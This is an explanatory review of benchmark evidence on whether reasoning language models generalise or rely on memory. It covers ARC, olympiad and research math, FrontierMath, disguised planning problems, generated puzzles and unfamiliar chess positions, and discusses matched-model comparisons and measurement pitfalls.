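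The verifier determines how many of the correct candidates found by the search become final answers. If Land's system had relied on votes alone, it would have lost 24 grids for which it had a correct candidate. Imbue found that checking whether a program reproduces the demonstrations was not enough either. In one task, every demonstration has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left, while one test grid has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red passes every demonstration but fails the test. Imbue therefore based 90% of a program's score on reproducing the demonstrations, 7% on a model's rating of how well the program would carry over to the test grids, and 3% on simplicity.

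ARC suits all of these methods because every task comes with worked examples that software can check answers against. Berman thought the lack of such checks elsewhere was the main obstacle to applying his method more widely. For an open-ended argument, the only verifier may be another model with the same weaknesses as the one it judges. ARC Prize (2025) likewise wrote that current systems can reliably automate a kind of task under two conditions: the model must already know the domain well, and the task must provide verifiable feedback.

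Models can also learn to reproduce some of the gains from search. SOAR, which won second prize among the 2025 competition's papers, trains a language model on the records of its own searches so that the model proposes better programs the next time. ARC Prize reports that SOAR solves up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. Commercial models have matched the gains from outside loops even faster. At the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched the 54% that Poetiq's loop had reached, at about half the cost. In February, the month ARC Prize announced Land's 72.9%, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about a third of his system's cost per task.

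## Exam and research problems newer than the model

Unlike ARC tasks, exam questions and research problems do not each have their own rule. Testers who want to prevent a model from using memorised answers therefore use problems that appeared after its training data ended, or unpublished problems.

Developers often state when a model's training data ends, but the release date is a safer limit because they can add newer material in the later stages of training. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the release date for models whose developers gave no cutoff.

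A new problem can sometimes be solved with a familiar technique. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, point out that contest organisers vet their problems for originality, and argue that new contest problems therefore require new high-level strategies. Only some do. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a programming problem with two strings of 0s and 1s, which asks how few digits must change for the shorter string to appear inside the longer one. Trying every position could take hundreds of billions of comparisons, but a contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard method, can recognise that it applies and reuse old code.

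A fall in scores on a new test is also ambiguous. The new test may be harder, or contamination may have inflated scores on the old one, as Deveci and Ataman (2025) note in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a review of 52 benchmarks. Comparing a reasoning model with a matched standard model on the same new problems avoids this ambiguity, but few testers do it.

### New puzzles and course questions

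The FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did make that comparison, in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). The team found 41 college questions by searching the web for phrases such as "Spring 2025" together with "solutions". It also took 36 problems from recent contests on LeetCode, a programming site, and 31 puzzles from Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort sixteen words into four groups.

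For the other problems, the team encrypted new messages with known types of cipher and wrote 19 word puzzles in the style of an American radio quiz. A typical quiz question asks for a world capital whose letters can be rearranged to spell a much-advertised drug (Tripoli, Lipitor). Each model attempted every problem four times. The table gives average accuracy without and with extended reasoning.

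| Model | Ciphers | Course questions | Radio-style puzzles | Connections | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51% → 59% | 52% → 57% | 34% → 55% | 45% → 60% | 19% → 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% → 63% | 46% → 63% | 48% → 51% | 35% → 53% | 18% → 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% → 49% | 54% → 55% | 9% → 46% | 20% → 24% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30% → 34% | 41% → 47% | 9% → 29% | 28% → 56% | 18% → 24% |
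| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 61% → 67% | 57% → 57% | 21% → 41% | 70% → 51% | 19% → 27% |

The first four rows each compare two settings of one model, and the last compares two separately trained versions. Reasoning raised the average in 23 of the 25 comparisons, though two of those gains were less than a point. With so few problems, many of the smaller gains are no larger than the variation between runs. But such a consistent pattern is unlikely to come from chance or from stored answers.

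The two exceptions have possible explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some programs that expected their input in the wrong format, which the team counted as errors. On the word puzzles, the team noticed that many models wrote very long lists of possibilities even with reasoning turned off. If the July version of Qwen3 did this on Connections, its 70% is the score of a model that worked through possibilities before answering. If other models did the same, the table would understate how much reasoning helps them.

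GPT-5 improved much more between its "minimal" and high-effort settings, from 8% to 94% on Connections and from 41% to 76% on the course questions. These two settings are less comparable, because the team suspected that OpenAI sent "minimal" questions to a different, probably smaller model.

Using more tokens did not always improve accuracy. The team found that reasoning models needed only a few thousand extra tokens to outperform standard ones on hard problems. Even at low effort, GPT-5 scored 89% on Connections and 70% on the course questions. Qwen3-Next, a smaller model, averaged about 30,000 tokens with reasoning on, far more than the other models. It still scored only 27% on Connections, compared with 70% for its standard version, though some of its answers may have been cut off.

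Reasoning helped much less on tasks that did not require working anything out. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 75% of detailed formatting instructions without reasoning and 71% with it. The team also wrote 39 questions about obscure facts, such as how many Premier League goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored. With reasoning, Claude's accuracy on these questions fell from 72% to 69%, while DeepSeek V3.1's rose from 68% to 71%. If long reasoning mainly helped models retrieve stored material, it should have helped more on these questions. The evidence is only suggestive, because recalling a fact is different from recalling a method.

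The gains were also small on 281 new questions about images. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46% to 51% overall and Claude Sonnet 4 from 36% to 38%. GPT-4.1, a standard model, scored 50%, the same as o4-mini at medium effort. Models used the extra tokens to list more clues and recheck details. But reasoning in words cannot recover a detail that the model failed to see, and a model that misread a diagram could repeat the mistake throughout its reasoning.

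The team ran Gemini 3 Pro once on the text problems when Google released it in November 2025. The model got every course question right and scored at least 89% on the ciphers and both kinds of word puzzle. By then some of the problems had been online for months, so the test no longer ruled out recall. The team stopped updating the text part.

### Which programming problems gain from reasoning

LiveCodeBench Pro contains 584 problems from leading programming contests up to April 2025. Zheng and colleagues collected them while the contests were running, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it needs.

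They rate models on the Elo scale, which contest sites use for people. On this scale, a contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

```
1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))
```

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when its rating equals the problem's, and each extra 400 points in the model's rating multiplies its odds of success by ten. Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy, those up to 3,000 as medium and the rest as hard.

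| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 557 | 1,020 |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 32.4% | 5.6% | 0% | 984 | 2,712 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1,442 | 16,716 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 16.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 804 | 3,554 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 | 19,075 |

Claude provides the closest comparison because only the setting changes. Its gain of 188 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given problem, but all of the improvement came on easy problems. R1 beat the original V3 by 885 points. The March revision of V3, still a standard model, closed almost half of that gap with about a sixth of R1's tokens, so better training can also produce large gains without very long reasoning.

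The gain depended heavily on the kind of problem. It was largest in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, where R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points above V3's. It was also large on problems that Zheng and colleagues call knowledge-heavy, which are much easier for someone who has the right template ready. For example, R1's rating was about 700 points above V3's on problems that use segment trees, a standard data structure.

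Reasoning added little on observation-heavy problems, which depend on spotting one idea. In one example, two players take turns repainting pairs of cells in a row, and the solver must say who wins. Someone who works out small cases by computer may notice that the values eventually repeat every 34 cells, and can then write a program to solve the problem in fewer than twenty lines. In game theory, the category that includes this problem, R1's gain from reasoning was among its smallest, and Claude did slightly worse with reasoning on.

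One would expect this pattern if long reasoning mostly helps a model choose, adapt and combine methods it has stored. Combinatorics fits this explanation less well, because the medallists classed it as requiring careful derivation more than ready templates. The combinatorics results suggest that reasoning models can also carry out long derivations that standard models get wrong.

Repeated attempts helped with different categories of problem. With ten attempts instead of one, o4-mini's rating at medium effort rose from 1,793 to 2,334. Three of the five categories that gained most were observation-heavy. A contest judge is an unusually good verifier, and the researchers think these categories gained because a contestant can often guess the key idea and use the judge to confirm it.

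No model solved any hard problem, even with several attempts. But all the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and results in mathematics show that a score near zero can quickly go out of date.

### Olympiad proofs

MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems come out. Its first paper, by Balunovic and colleagues, covers 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions. It leaves out standard models because they consistently did worse than reasoning models, so the results show how good reasoning models have become but not how much of that is due to reasoning.

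The best models already did very well on contests that ask only for a final answer. GPT-5 averaged 91% across four of them. It scored 88% on HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, compared with 67% for the top 1% of human entrants. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 after these contests, so its training data could have included the problems.

Proofs were much harder. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Former olympiad contestants marked each proof out of seven, for a maximum total of 42. The team eventually tested eleven reasoning models, with four attempts per problem.

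Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect. The most expensive model, o1-pro, cost $228 to run and averaged 1.2 marks out of 42, while R1 cost $2 and averaged 2.0. R1's May revision, which DeepSeek released after the contest, scored highest, at about 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 25%. Petrov and colleagues list Gemini as older than the problems, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, puts the best model released before the contest at just below 5%.

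The mistakes reflect how developers had trained these models, usually rewarding only the final answer. In the olympiad, models often noticed a pattern in small cases and claimed without proof that it always held. They also put final answers in boxes, as their training had taught them, even when the problem called for a proof. On one problem, the Qwen team's QwQ correctly found that the answer was "all even numbers" but then boxed the number 2.

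Models also presented almost every answer as a correct solution, even when it was wrong, and most tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. They graded finished proofs poorly too. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 marks, while human markers gave them 0.9. Sampling more proofs and having such a model choose among them would therefore have helped little.

A year later the results had reversed. On the 2026 olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 98.2% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card in April, after the March contest, so GPT-5.4's score is safer evidence. Automatic marking had also improved, and a panel of three models gave almost the same marks as people.

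The best models scored just under 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In December 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 86% on the Putnam, the main American undergraduate mathematics contest, with its solutions marked by the contest's official jury. That score would have placed it among the top three people. Software built around the model helped it write proofs, so the result does not measure a single chain of reasoning.

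The 95% score on the 2026 olympiad is strong evidence that reasoning models can solve new problems, because no model could have memorised the answers before the olympiad took place and it is very hard to earn 95% on full proofs by guessing. The results do not show what caused the rise from 5% to 95%, because the models differ in size, data and training, and MathArena's main results include no matched standard model. Olympiad problems also draw on a fairly small stock of techniques, which anyone can study in past papers.

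### Questions from new research papers

MathArena also writes questions from mathematics papers published in the previous few months, to test more than contest techniques. A language model turns the main result in a paper's abstract into a question with a definite answer and checks that earlier work does not already settle it. A person then reviews the question. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of 103 such questions from January to April 2026. The project did not test a matched standard model, and some of the papers came out before GPT-5.5.

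A model may give a correct formula without being able to justify it. In a companion test, the researchers make a result false, for example by reversing an implication, and ask for a proof. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, but it tried to prove most of the false statements. Because the prompt asks for a proof, the models may fail partly out of a habit of going along with requests. Still, *Beyond Benchmarks* is right to treat this failure as a serious obstacle to using these models in research.

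### FrontierMath and unsolved problems

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps FrontierMath's problems unpublished so that models cannot memorise them. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

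The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after a review that found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, a solver that answered every problem correctly would have lost marks on the faulty ones but still scored about 58% on the original set, so the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

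The more serious objection is that OpenAI, which developed Astra, had access to some of the problems. Balunovic and colleagues criticise private benchmarks for such selective access and because outsiders cannot check the results. Astra's score partly weakens this objection, because it missed about one problem in the whole set and so must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had not seen. Access could still have helped OpenAI learn what kinds of problem to train on. The comparison with 2025 involves different models, and neither figure comes with a result from a matched standard model.

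Testing a model on unsolved problems rules out memorised answers more firmly than keeping the answers secret. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Unless someone had already published a solution that Epoch missed, the model cannot have recalled these answers, though it may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians usually do. Epoch did not run a standard model on the same problems, and with only two successes, even a score of zero for a standard model would be weak evidence of how much the reasoning contributed.

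## Generated puzzles, disguised problems and unfamiliar chess positions

New contest problems are scarce, and each stops being new once its solution is public. Researchers have two easier ways to keep a model from using stored answers. They can write a program that generates as many problems as they need at a chosen difficulty, or disguise a known problem by keeping its logic and changing its words. Either way, they can compare results on problems that differ in one respect, such as the size of a puzzle or the names of the objects in it. A model can still use a stored method, but researchers can make that method harder to recognise or carry out.

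### School arithmetic with a misleading detail

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied both ideas to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks that a program fills in. For example, a question might ask how many rolls a café sells in a day if it sells 24 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Its template would have blanks for the café, the rolls and the 24. The study generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models, mostly open standard models prompted to write a chain of thought.

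For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, a pattern that contamination would produce. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. But GPT-4o's score hardly fell, so the finding applied mostly to smaller models.

The evidence has weakened even for those models. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight, the effect lost significance under all four other prompt formats tested.

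In the better-known part of *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this part. In the café question, the added clause might be that six of the rolls went to customers who came by bicycle. A model that subtracts the six gets 66 instead of 72. Adding one such clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and giving the models examples with similar distractions did not prevent the errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data, where nearly every number in a school problem is needed.

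*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt this test with controls. Its figures imply that a misleading clause lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. A neutral filler clause lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points if it contained a number but had no measurable effect if it had no digits, so the number caused the drop rather than the extra length. A chain of thought doesn't help if the model has already selected that number for the calculation at the start. The comparison varied only whether the model showed its working, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training models to reason at length.

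### Planning problems in disguise

Planning problems can be disguised more thoroughly. In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, the solver gets the rules for each action and must list, in order, the moves that turn a starting arrangement of stacked blocks into a required one, moving one block at a time. A disguised version gives the same rules in unrelated words, so that "stack the red block on the blue block" might become "lend the lamp to the violin". A program that searches for plans does not use the words' meanings, so the disguise does not affect it.

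*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview within a week of its release on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It used plain Blocksworld and a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. Because Mystery Blocksworld was already public, it also used a new disguise made from random strings. The follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), added the o1-mini result for the random-string version. The table gives results for prompts without a worked example.

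| Model | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | — |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | — |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

No standard model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, even with a worked example. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised problems back into ordinary Blocksworld raised its score only to 10%.

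The comparison between Llama and o1-mini is the most useful. Llama did slightly better than o1-mini on the plain problems but solved almost none of the disguised ones, while o1-mini solved nearly a fifth. If o1-mini's training had only improved its recall of Blocksworld, its advantage should have appeared on the plain problems. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides reasoning.

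Even so, changing the names lowered o1-preview's scores, though it would not have affected a solver that worked only from the stated rules. The model lost nearly half its score on Mystery Blocksworld and more than half on the random strings. On freight-delivery problems, its accuracy fell from 94% to 52% when the researchers replaced the names.

o1-preview also struggled in other ways. On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, each needing at least 20 moves, it scored 24% without any disguise. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%. It was expensive too, at $42 per 100 problems compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary planning program solved all 600 problems in a fraction of a second each. A standard model in a loop with a verifier had reached 82% on some of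 the plain problems, so o1's training was not the only way to improve on a single direct answer.

### Planning in 2025 and 2026

These results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models much harder problems in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, lift scheduling and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They generated 45 new problems in each domain, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and disguised them by replacing every name with a random string. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

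| System | Plain, of 360 | Disguised, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, the only recent standard model in the table, dropped to zero when the problems were disguised. R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. By 2026, the best reasoning model did about as well on problems disguised with meaningless strings as a program that had won the satisficing track (finding any valid plan) of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The program had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor and often needed only seconds, while the model used far more computing power.

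Gemini's chains of thought show that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and could then use what it knew about them. In Blocksworld, for instance, it often used the familiar method of putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved 134 disguised problems in them, compared with 141 plain ones. In the recognised domains, it solved 97 disguised problems and 104 plain ones. Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group when they were disguised, so recognising the domain cannot explain most of its success.

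Small differences in these scores mean little because each model attempted each problem only once. Gemini 3 Pro even solved more disguised Blocksworld problems (39) than undisguised ones (35).

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Similarly, o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on plain Blocksworld problems and 111 seconds on those with random strings. This suggests that models need less reasoning when the names are familiar, and can make up some of the loss by thinking for longer when they are not. Corrêa and colleagues plausibly credit GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 to training for reasoning, but they had no matched pair of models to test this.

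### Making a puzzle larger

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used matched pairs, including a single model with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model. The paper varied difficulty by changing the number of pieces in four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

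The researchers found different results across three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead, and their lead grew with the size of the puzzle. On the largest, both kinds of model scored zero. Reasoning raised the puzzle size at which the models failed completely, but the researchers concluded that both kinds face the same fundamental limits.

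A collapse to zero looks more mysterious than it is. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the puzzle with probability

```
p^(2^n − 1)
```

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 99% | Success if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
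| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |

The model's ability is the same in every row of a column, yet its score drops from excellent to zero within a few disks. If training makes each move ten times less likely to go wrong, the drop comes about three disks later. So if reasoning makes a model follow a method more reliably, the collapse should come later, and no fundamental limit is needed to explain it.

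Alex Lawsen quickly replied to the Apple paper with *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply attributes some failures to limits on how much a model can write. At about 12 tokens per move, listing the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes around 98,000 tokens, so a model can have the right method and still be unable to give the full answer. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, and an automatic marker that doesn't check for this will count every answer to them as a failure.

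Lawsen and Claude also argue that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but almost no search, because a simple rule gives each one. They recommend accepting other answer formats, such as a program that prints the moves. This would separate knowing the method from carrying it out, but it would not show that a model can reason about something new. Programming textbooks commonly use the puzzle to teach recursion, so a model could easily have memorised the program.

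The output limit does not explain every failure. A five-disk solution takes about 370 tokens and a six-disk solution about 760, which any of these models can write. Yet when researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon later ran the puzzle within token limits, most open models did well with up to five disks and failed completely with six or more. A constant error rate per move doesn't explain such a steep drop either, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time over 31 moves should succeed about 64% of the time over 63. These models must have become less reliable as the sequence grew, perhaps because they lost track of where the disks were.

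Reasoning models can get some long sequences right, though. In the planning tests, several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a lift-scheduling problem. The Apple result still holds for the comparison between matched models, in which long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles and was wasted on small ones. The scores of zero on the largest puzzles are much weaker evidence, because they combine failures of reasoning with slips, output limits and faulty puzzles.

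### Generated puzzles that fit the token limit

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran that later Tower of Hanoi test as part of *BeyondBench*, a benchmark meant to avoid these faults. They presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark has 44 tasks in 117 variations, and each task can produce more than 10^15 different problems. The easy tasks include sums, averages and counting. In the medium ones, the model continues number sequences. The hard ones include Sudoku, colouring a network so that no two neighbours share a colour, and the Tower of Hanoi.

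For many of the hard puzzles, solver programs first confirm that the problem has a solution. If it has several, the benchmark accepts any of them. The benchmark also estimates how many tokens the prompt and answer will need and adds an allowance for reasoning. If the total exceeds 85% of the model's limit, it shrinks the problem by a fifth and checks again. Under this rule, a model that can write 32,000 tokens gets at most 8 disks, whose solution takes about 3,060 tokens.

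Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models and concluded that training for reasoning barely helps. Their main evidence is that the "thinking" version of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.1% overall, while the other version scored 68.9%. But both versions wrote about 4,600 tokens per answer, so the study was comparing two models that reason at length. Microsoft's Phi-4 models are a better test because their standard versions give short answers.

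| Standard and reasoning version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55% → 70% | 25% → 53% | 16% → 26% | 900 → 7,000 |
| Phi-4 | 79% → 72% | 38% → 61% | 28% → 36% | 700 → 7,200 |
| Qwen3 30B | 89% → 91% | 75% → 75% | 43% → 41% | 4,700 → 4,600 |

Reasoning improved both Phi models by 23 points or more on medium tasks and by 8 to 10 on hard ones. It made the larger model worse on easy tasks, as the Apple researchers had found with small puzzles. On hard tasks, the reasoning version of Phi-4 followed the required answer format 76% of the time, compared with 97% for the standard version. Some of its errors may therefore have been badly formatted or unfinished answers, in which case the table understates how much reasoning helped.

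The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 29%, GPT-4.1 47%, o3 62% and GPT-5 72%. But GPT-5 could use tools, for example to run code, and without them it scored 50%, only about three points above GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are both standard models, but GPT-4.1 wrote 3,700 tokens per hard problem, more than six times as many as GPT-4o. Part of the difference between their scores may come from how much they reason without being asked.

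The benchmark also supports Lawsen and Claude's point about measuring difficulty. Accuracy fell from 80–90% on 4×4 Sudoku to below 10% on 9×9 grids. But on puzzles in which letters stand for digits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS improved from 78% to 90% as the words got longer. Longer words add constraints that rule out wrong answers, which can make a bigger puzzle easier.

In slides from the ICLR presentation, Srivastava and colleagues report that standard models made their first error around move 23 of a 127-move task, the length of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, and reasoning models around move 89. This fits the idea that training reduces the error rate without eliminating errors. Self-correction introduced an error in 88% of attempts. Larger reasoning budgets helped weak models most on the hard tasks, by 24% to 44%, while o3 gained at most 4%.

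The team also trained five models on the benchmark's own problems and tested them on new ones. Scores rose by 27% to 38% on easy and medium tasks and by 10% to 15% on hard ones. The models could not reuse answers from training, so they must have learned methods, or at least the expected format. This supports Chollet's 2019 warning that part of a high score can come from practice on generated problems.

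### Chess positions of decreasing familiarity

Blocksworld's disguise is a single step from familiar to unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, wanted a scale. Chess suits this because all games start from the same position and the openings fill books and databases, but there are about 10^43 possible positions. The rules stay the same however strange the position is. The team made 1,500 positions, 500 of each kind:

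- Familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Near-familiar positions come from ten random legal moves by each side from the start, and do not occur in the database. They still look roughly like the early part of a game.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

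Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then judged how much the move had cost. It values positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the loss from a move is

```
loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000)
```

with both values from the point of view of the player who moved. The best move loses 0, and a loss above 100 is usually a serious blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000, because the team treats it as losing the game.

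Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. The table shows its average loss in each kind of position. They report each improvement as a percentage, from which the starting values can be calculated, with small rounding differences.

| Positions | Minimal effort | Moderate effort | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Tokens at moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 40 | 77% | 3,400 |
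| Near-familiar | 493 | 72 | 420 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Random | 846 | 299 | 547 | 65% | 17,000 |

For example, in one of the random positions, White is in check. At minimal effort, GPT-5 gave an illegal knight move that left White in check. At moderate effort, it answered the check by capturing a piece with the knight, which was legal but lost the game. Stockfish's choice, a king move, would have left White clearly better.

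### Two ways to measure the same gain

Raising reasoning effort from minimal to moderate reduced the average loss per move by 547 centipawns in random positions, the least familiar kind, and by only 40 in familiar ones. The gap between the two shrank from 795 centipawns to 287. In percentage terms, however, reasoning helped least in random positions, and the ratio of the average loss there to the loss in familiar positions rose from 16 to 25.

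Both descriptions are correct. A model that starts with a loss of 51 cannot reduce it by more than 51, so comparing absolute gains favours random positions. Relative gains correct for this, but they can easily make a small remaining loss look like a large difference. The gap of 25 depends as much on GPT-5 playing familiar openings almost perfectly as on its mistakes elsewhere. Similarly, more effort removed about the same share of DeepSeek's errors on both ARC tests, but added more points on the harder one.

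Pleiss and colleagues prefer the relative measure, and conclude that chains of thought mainly amplify memory instead of enabling a model to generalise. But the results for the near-familiar positions do not fit this conclusion well. If reasoning mainly amplified memory, the relative gain should have been largest in the familiar positions. It was largest in the near-familiar ones, none of which occurs in the database, so GPT-5 probably couldn't recall a move for them as it could in a known opening.

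The paper also divides the relative gain by the number of tokens, and finds that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions, 7.2% in near-familiar ones and 3.8% in random ones. This comparison is misleading because the total reduction cannot exceed 100%, however many tokens the model uses. GPT-5 used 17,000 tokens in the random positions, so even perfect play would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In centipawns, 1,000 tokens reduced the loss least in familiar positions, by about 12, compared with about 36 in near-familiar positions and 32 in random ones.

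### What the caveats do to the conclusion

The researchers acknowledge that the three kinds of position differ in more than familiarity. Random positions have fewer pieces and depend more on calculating immediate threats. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that learned by playing itself, had average losses ranging from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds. If its highest average loss was in the random positions, as seems likely, that loss was about 14 times its lowest, a ratio nearly as large as GPT-5's at minimal effort. Leela also learned from ordinary games, so its gap could reflect unfamiliarity as well as difficulty.

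Pleiss and colleagues rely more on illegal moves than on weak ones as evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them might need longer in an unfamiliar position but should not break them more often. At minimal effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in about two thirds of the random positions. At moderate effort, it still did so in about 12% of them, but it made no illegal moves in the near-familiar positions.

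In the paper's breakdown, GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves in 21.9% of random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others. Nearly all of its remaining illegal moves therefore came from missing a check or responding to it wrongly. When it was not in check, reasoning almost eliminated illegal moves, even on boards unlike any in normal play.

The smaller relative gain in random positions seems to come largely from illegal moves. With those excluded, reasoning reduced the average loss by 65% in both familiar and random positions and by 76% in near-familiar ones. The two equal reductions may be partly coincidental, because GPT-5 found far more legal moves at moderate effort, so the averages at the two settings cover different positions.

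At minimal effort, GPT-5's legal moves in random positions were no better than legal moves picked at random, so it had little skill there for reasoning to amplify. With reasoning, its average loss on legal moves fell from 537 centipawns to 186. GPT-5 presumably still used stored knowledge, such as how the pieces move and what they are worth, but it had to combine that knowledge for a position it had never seen. Whether this counts as memory depends, as with ARC, on how large the stored units of knowledge are.

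No people played these positions, so nobody knows how much of the decline is specific to language models. Expert players also rely on familiar patterns and might well choose worse moves on a random board. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that used letters instead of the usual symbols. The participants were slower with letters but still made errors less than 1% of the time. This supports the expectation that people would follow the rules, but looking for checks is much simpler than choosing a move from a line of text.

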